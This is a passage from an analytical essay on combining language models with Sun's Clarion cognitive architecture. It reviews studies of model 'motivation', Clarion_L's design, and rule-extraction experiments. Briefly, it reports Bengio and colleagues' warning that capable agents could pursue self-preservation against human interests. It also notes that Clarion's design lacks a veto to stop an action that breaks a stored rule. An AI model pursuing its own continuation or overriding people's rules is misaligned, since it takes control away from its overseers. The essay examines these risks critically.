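How completely language models lack motivation is also uncertain. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the team repeated the question. Coding tasks tended to score high and repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion, low. When a model later had to choose between two tasks, it was more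 likely to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate session.

Ratings also correlated with performance, as scored by another language model, at 0.33 to 0.41. The team then added short statements to the tasks. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings, while calling a task futile lowered the ratings, apparent effort and quality of the work. Statements meant to motivate the models had mixed effects on quality.

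Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, but the researchers make no claim about an inner state. Part of the link between the models' ratings and their performance may exist because low ratings reflect predicted failure. The tasks included physical actions and illegal requests, and models often explained low ratings by saying that they were unable to do something. Models also gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do in person. In a separate survey, participants expected people to be keen on this and AI to be unmotivated. The models may have learned how people write about motivation without acquiring much motivation themselves.

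These patterns differ from the drives Sun has in mind, which persist from one task to the next and shape Clarion's goals and rewards. The models in the study responded to tasks that someone else had set, and one added sentence could change their ratings considerably. So the study doesn't refute Sun, but it does raise a practical problem, because a language model inside Clarion might have learned human-like preferences from its training text, and these could conflict with the drives that are supposed to direct it.

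Other researchers think AI should have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that highly capable agents could come to pursue self-preservation or other aims that conflict with human interests. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with an estimate of its uncertainty, but would not act in the world to achieve goals. It could also judge whether another AI system's proposed action is too dangerous to allow.

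Sun's argument that a system without motives would be aimless is weak against this design, because the people who ask the questions supply the aims. It is stronger for a household robot or any other system that has to act for long periods without instructions. Even then, people could give the system the goals it needs, and needing goals doesn't show that it needs human drives. One way to test that claim would be to vary the strength of the power and deference drives in a working Clarion agent and see how readily it accepts correction. Sun's three papers report no such experiment.

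## How would language models fit into Clarion, and what has been tested?

Language models would give Clarion the broad implicit knowledge and command of language that it lacks. In the September 2025 paper, Sun adds that Clarion's small networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means losing what they learned earlier as they learn something new. Before language models, adding natural language to Clarion looked like an enormous job with little bearing on the rest of the architecture.

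Sun also wants Clarion to capture more of a person's inner dialogue. Clarion has already modelled this dialogue in creative problem solving, where explicit processes gather and analyse information and pass it to implicit processes. When an idea emerges, explicit processes check it and, if it fails, send it back to the implicit processes. A language model could serve as the implicit side of this dialogue in many other tasks, since it works by receiving and producing text.

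### From the edge of Clarion to its core

A designer could give language models a small or large role in Clarion. They could describe camera images, translate between ordinary language and Clarion's internal representations, turn general directives into detailed motor commands, or serve as implicit memory. Sun prefers a fifth option, in which several language models, each fine-tuned for a different job, take over all the implicit processes, including intuition and instinct. This option includes the other four and suits any architecture that already separates implicit from explicit processes.

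Sun's preferred option also depends most heavily on his disputed comparison of language models with the human mind. It requires language models to make the judgments that people make by intuition, while a translator between English and Clarion's rules would be useful whether or not language models have intuition.

A close precedent is *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024), which discusses building language models into separate modules of an architecture and setting up collections of small agents that interact. It also proposes a Clarion-inspired design that extracts symbolic representations from a language model and uses them to guide the model's prompts. Romero and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Sun nevertheless cited this work, along with AlphaGeometry, in October 2024 when he answered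 "a definite yes" to whether combining language models and symbolic processing within Clarion can produce synergy. AlphaGeometry is not a version of Clarion, so its success supports hybrids in general more than a Clarion hybrid in particular.

### How the two levels would work together

Clarion_L, the October 2024 version, uses separate language models for intuition and instinct. The 2025 specification also allows models that activate drives and review past attempts. Sun considered connecting the levels through Clarion's original concept and feature nodes, but judged that too limiting for language models. He set aside embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, because they would need a longer and more technical treatment. When ordinary language links the levels, a prompt from the top level replaces top-down activation, and the model's reply replaces bottom-up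 activation. The top level can then check the reply against its explicit knowledge, refine or correct it, or substitute its own answer.

The specification combines the levels differently in the two subsystems. For actions, Clarion still picks a level at random, weighted by each level's past success, as in the original. If the top level has no relevant knowledge, the language model chooses the action. For reasoning, both levels work at once and Clarion keeps the results of both. It may then merge them with either another language model or an inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules. This difference makes sense because an agent can take only one action at a time but can consider several conclusions.

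The random choice is harder to reconcile with the top level's role as a check. Suppose a householder tells the agent never to enter the bedroom, and the agent stores this as a rule. When the random choice selects the language model, the specification has no step that checks the model's proposed action against the rule. The top level could include the rule in the model's prompt, but the model might still fail to follow it. Sun mentions the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's idea that the conscious mind can veto actions that begin implicitly, yet the specification has no such veto, which a system that people are supposed to control would need.

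### Fetching a knife in an unfamiliar house

In Sun's main example, an agent is asked for a knife in an unfamiliar house. The action-centered subsystem finds no useful rule at its top level, so it prompts its language model. The model has no information about this house either, and its output is to think first. The subsystem then puts the goal and the events so far into working memory and directs the non-action-centered subsystem to reason. Explicit knowledge doesn't help there, but the language model outputs "try the kitchen of the house", since kitchens usually contain knives. This suggestion returns through working memory, and the agent goes to the kitchen. The same process then narrows down where in the kitchen to look.

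When the agent delivers the knife, the satisfied drives produce a reward. The language model that selects actions learns from it, and Clarion can extract a rule, perhaps to look for knives in the kitchen first. If the agent fails and can try again, another language model reviews the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.

In this example, a language model supplies every useful idea, and explicit knowledge fails both times. Clarion supplies the order of the steps, the memory and the reward. A language model that could move around the house would probably suggest the kitchen without Clarion. The case for two levels would have been stronger with an errand in which explicit knowledge corrected a bad hunch.

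### Memory, reward and learning

Working memory in this design has a limited number of slots for text and loses its contents fairly quickly. Episodic memory lasts longer. It records what the agent perceived and did and what reward it received, and Clarion retrieves these records by importance, relevance and recency. After a task, records of unsuccessful attempts fade faster than the record of the final one, and general summaries fade slowest. Neural networks learn from these records to predict the next action or situation, which lets the agent rehearse a plan before carrying it out.

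The source of the reward is less clear than in the original Clarion. Sun suggests that a fine-tuned language model could estimate how well an outcome satisfies the drives. But somebody has to fine-tune that model, so the reward may again depend on an outside trainer, and Sun doesn't specify what data would train the model to recognise a satisfied drive. If its estimates are wrong, the rest of the system will learn to do whatever the model rates highly.

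Learning runs in both directions, as before. Clarion can pass explicit knowledge down by fine-tuning a language model on it or including it in a prompt. It can move knowledge up by running an extraction algorithm or prompting the language model to write rules. It then refines the rules much as the original Clarion did, except that it returns a failed rule to its previous version, or deletes the rule if it has none.

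In January 2024, Sun described one advantage of Clarion as its ability to change a system's behaviour immediately through explicit knowledge, without repeated tuning. That advantage applies to only part of the 2025 design, which tunes several language models and keeps training them as the agent acts. Fine-tuning can also make a language model forget things it knew, so larger networks don't automatically solve the forgetting problem that Sun attributes to the small ones.

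### The four-trees puzzle

The 2025 paper reports no performance results, but the January 2024 paper describes an informal trial with an unnamed language model. Sun asked the model how to plant four trees at equal distances from one another, telling it to assume a three-dimensional space, and it failed. When he added that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in fewer than 30 words, the model correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. A gardener could do this by planting three trees around a hill and the fourth on top.

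Sun writes that the result "arguably shows the importance of symbolic processes" in guiding language models. However, a person wrote the hint, and it contained no geometry or rule of inference. The model may just have been sensitive to the wording. Its answer may also have varied from one attempt to the next, since Sun reports only one result for each prompt. To give this hint itself, Clarion's top level would have to know that the puzzle has a simple solution before any part of the system had solved it. Sun uses the puzzle again in the 2025 paper to explain how Clarion would choose among reasoning methods such as analogy, but he doesn't say whether the method works.

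### What the rule-extraction experiment found

Sun's group has tested one part of the design, the extraction of rules from a network that processes language. Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, tried to predict personality from 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays. Each essay had a high or low label for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and they used only the labels for openness to experience.

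Killian and Sun acknowledge that their experiment did not involve a large language model, despite the paper's title. They used SBERT, a smaller network that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. Most versions scored about 0.61 on F1, which combines two measures of accuracy. A stronger published method reaches about 0.7, but Killian and Sun chose a simple classifier to see whether adding rules would improve it.

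To find rules, they took every essay that the classifier had labelled correctly and masked a run of two to five words at each possible position. With runs of four words, a 600-word essay produces 597 masked copies. For each copy they calculated the loss difference:

L_d = loss(masked essay) − loss(original essay)

Killian and Sun used cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability, p, to the correct label. With this loss, L_d equals ln(p_original / p_masked). If masking four words lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, L_d is about 0.29. A large L_d means that the classifier relied on the masked words.

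Killian and Sun turned the phrases with the largest loss differences into rules, with separate sets for high and low openness. A rule applies when an essay contains a sufficiently similar phrase, and the rule's loss difference determines how much it counts. They then deleted rules whose success rate on the training essays fell below a cutoff, which was 65% in the reported examples. In one example, they also generalized the rules by masking one word at a time, so that each could match more phrases. If none of the broader versions succeeded, they restored the original rule.

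Finally, they compared the rules with the classifier on the training essays and used the rules only where they were more reliable. In all three reported examples, they used the rules only to predict low openness.

| How the rules were refined and applied | Classifier alone | Classifier with rules | Cases where rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion; strongest matching rule decides | 311 of 494 (63.0%) | 315 of 494 (63.8%) | 17% |
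| Deletion; all matching rules count | 294 of 494 (59.5%) | 298 of 494 (60.3%) | 22% |
| Generalization and deletion; all matching rules count | 154 of 247 (62.3%) | 156 of 247 (63.2%) | 47% |

In the three examples, the rules led to net gains of four, four and two correctly predicted essays. Chance could easily explain these gains. If the rules changed four predictions, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, all four would help one time in 16. If the rules changed more predictions and some of the changes hurt, a net gain of four would be even more likely by chance. Killian and Sun also selected these examples because the rules helped, and they don't report how often the rules failed to help. They describe the examples as "only illustrations, and far from comprehensive".

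They argue that the rules make the system easier to explain even when accuracy barely changes. Generalization seems useful, since the rules applied to nearly half of the cases in that example. But whether a rule applies depends on how similar SBERT rates two phrases. A reader can see which phrase matched, but not why SBERT rated it as similar. A match also doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the phrase in that essay.

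Killian and Sun prefer their method to prompting a language model for rules because theirs is deterministic and prompting can give varying results. Two months later, Sun's specification allowed either method. The experiment left out most of the proposed system, including actions, drives, prompts between the levels and learning after the initial training.

Killian and Sun presented the work in July 2025 as "ongoing experiments" and planned to continue with Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. As of March 2026, no title on Sun's list of major journal papers suggested a later test of Clarion with such a model, though a conference paper might not appear there.

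Groups working outside Clarion have tried to obtain rules from large language models. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) have a language model write executable rules for tasks such as text classification, which people can then edit. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) describes an attempt to tie rules to a model's internal mechanisms, on the grounds that most extraction methods produce symbolic approximations with no such connection. Killian and Sun's rules are open to the same criticism, because masking words shows how the output changes but not what happens inside the network.

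### What Clarion adds to other language agents

Much of the 2025 design comes from existing language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools and stored information. Sun takes three methods from them: alternating between reasoning and acting (ReAct), reviewing failed attempts (Reflexion), and retrieving and summarising memories (the generative agents of Park and colleagues). All three date from 2022 or 2023 and work without Clarion.

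Even Clarion's exchange of knowledge between levels has close counterparts in newer systems. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten cognitive architectures with 42 newer systems and treat learning across levels as Clarion's signature mechanism. They find much of it in SCALAR, which uses explicit descriptions of a skill's requirements and effects to guide a learned policy, then corrects the descriptions from experience. Another system, GraSP, uses past success to decide when to rely on stored skills, checks each step, and makes a new plan if repairs fail. Fan and Lan conclude that it closes the gap they had first identified in coordinating such skills. Their ratings are provisional, come from a single coder, and measure how fully a system implements a mechanism, not how much the mechanism helps. They also report that the similarities mostly arose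 independently, so Sun may have been right about what agents would need even if few developers got the idea from Clarion.

Clarion's drives are more distinctive, since most language agents take their goals from a user. Its reliance on a single theory of the mind to organise the whole system is also more distinctive. Sun says that Clarion_L is "more theory-driven and more psychologically validated" than other combinations of language models and cognitive architectures.

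The first half of that claim is fair, but the validation was done on the original Clarion. Its simulations matched human data using small networks that learned each task from scratch and were connected to rules through concept nodes. The new design replaces the networks with language models already trained on a vast amount of text, and replaces the connections with written prompts. A model's training text might also include descriptions of the psychological experiment it is used to simulate. Killian and Sun accept that it is still an open question whether Clarion's demonstrated benefits will carry over. To answer it, Sun's group would need to repeat the old simulations with the new components.

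### How much rigour and transparency would remain?

Sun wants a symbolic top level partly because it is precise and people can inspect it. In the 2025 specification, though, the top level of the reasoning subsystem stores knowledge as ordinary text. To apply strict rules, Clarion first has to translate the text into a formal language. Sun doesn't specify what would do the translating, but he notes elsewhere in the paper that language models can translate between text and internal representations.

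A theorem prover guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the statements it receives, so its conclusions can be false if a language model mistranslates the stored text into those statements. For example, if the text says that knives are in the kitchen and the model translates this as "every knife is in the kitchen", the prover can validly conclude that there are no knives in the dining room, even if there are some.

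Researchers have tried to make this step more reliable. *NL2CA* (2025) describes a system that turns people's accounts of their experience into if-then rules for a cognitive architecture. A language model first expresses the account in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. The logic gives the translation a stricter form, but a language model still has to understand the original text. Clarion could instead use an approach closer to that of Kovács and colleagues, who let a person review and edit the rules. Once someone had approved a rule, Clarion could apply it without another translation. But an agent meant to learn continuously would keep producing new rules for people to review.

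Merging the results creates a similar problem. If Clarion uses a language model to merge them, the model could replace a correct deduction with a plausible guess, so the final answer would be only as reliable as the model. An inference engine would preserve more of the rigour, but it would also need the language model's suggestions in a form it could process. Clarion could at least record each level's conclusions before merging them, so that people could see when the system had overridden a deduction, though not necessarily why.
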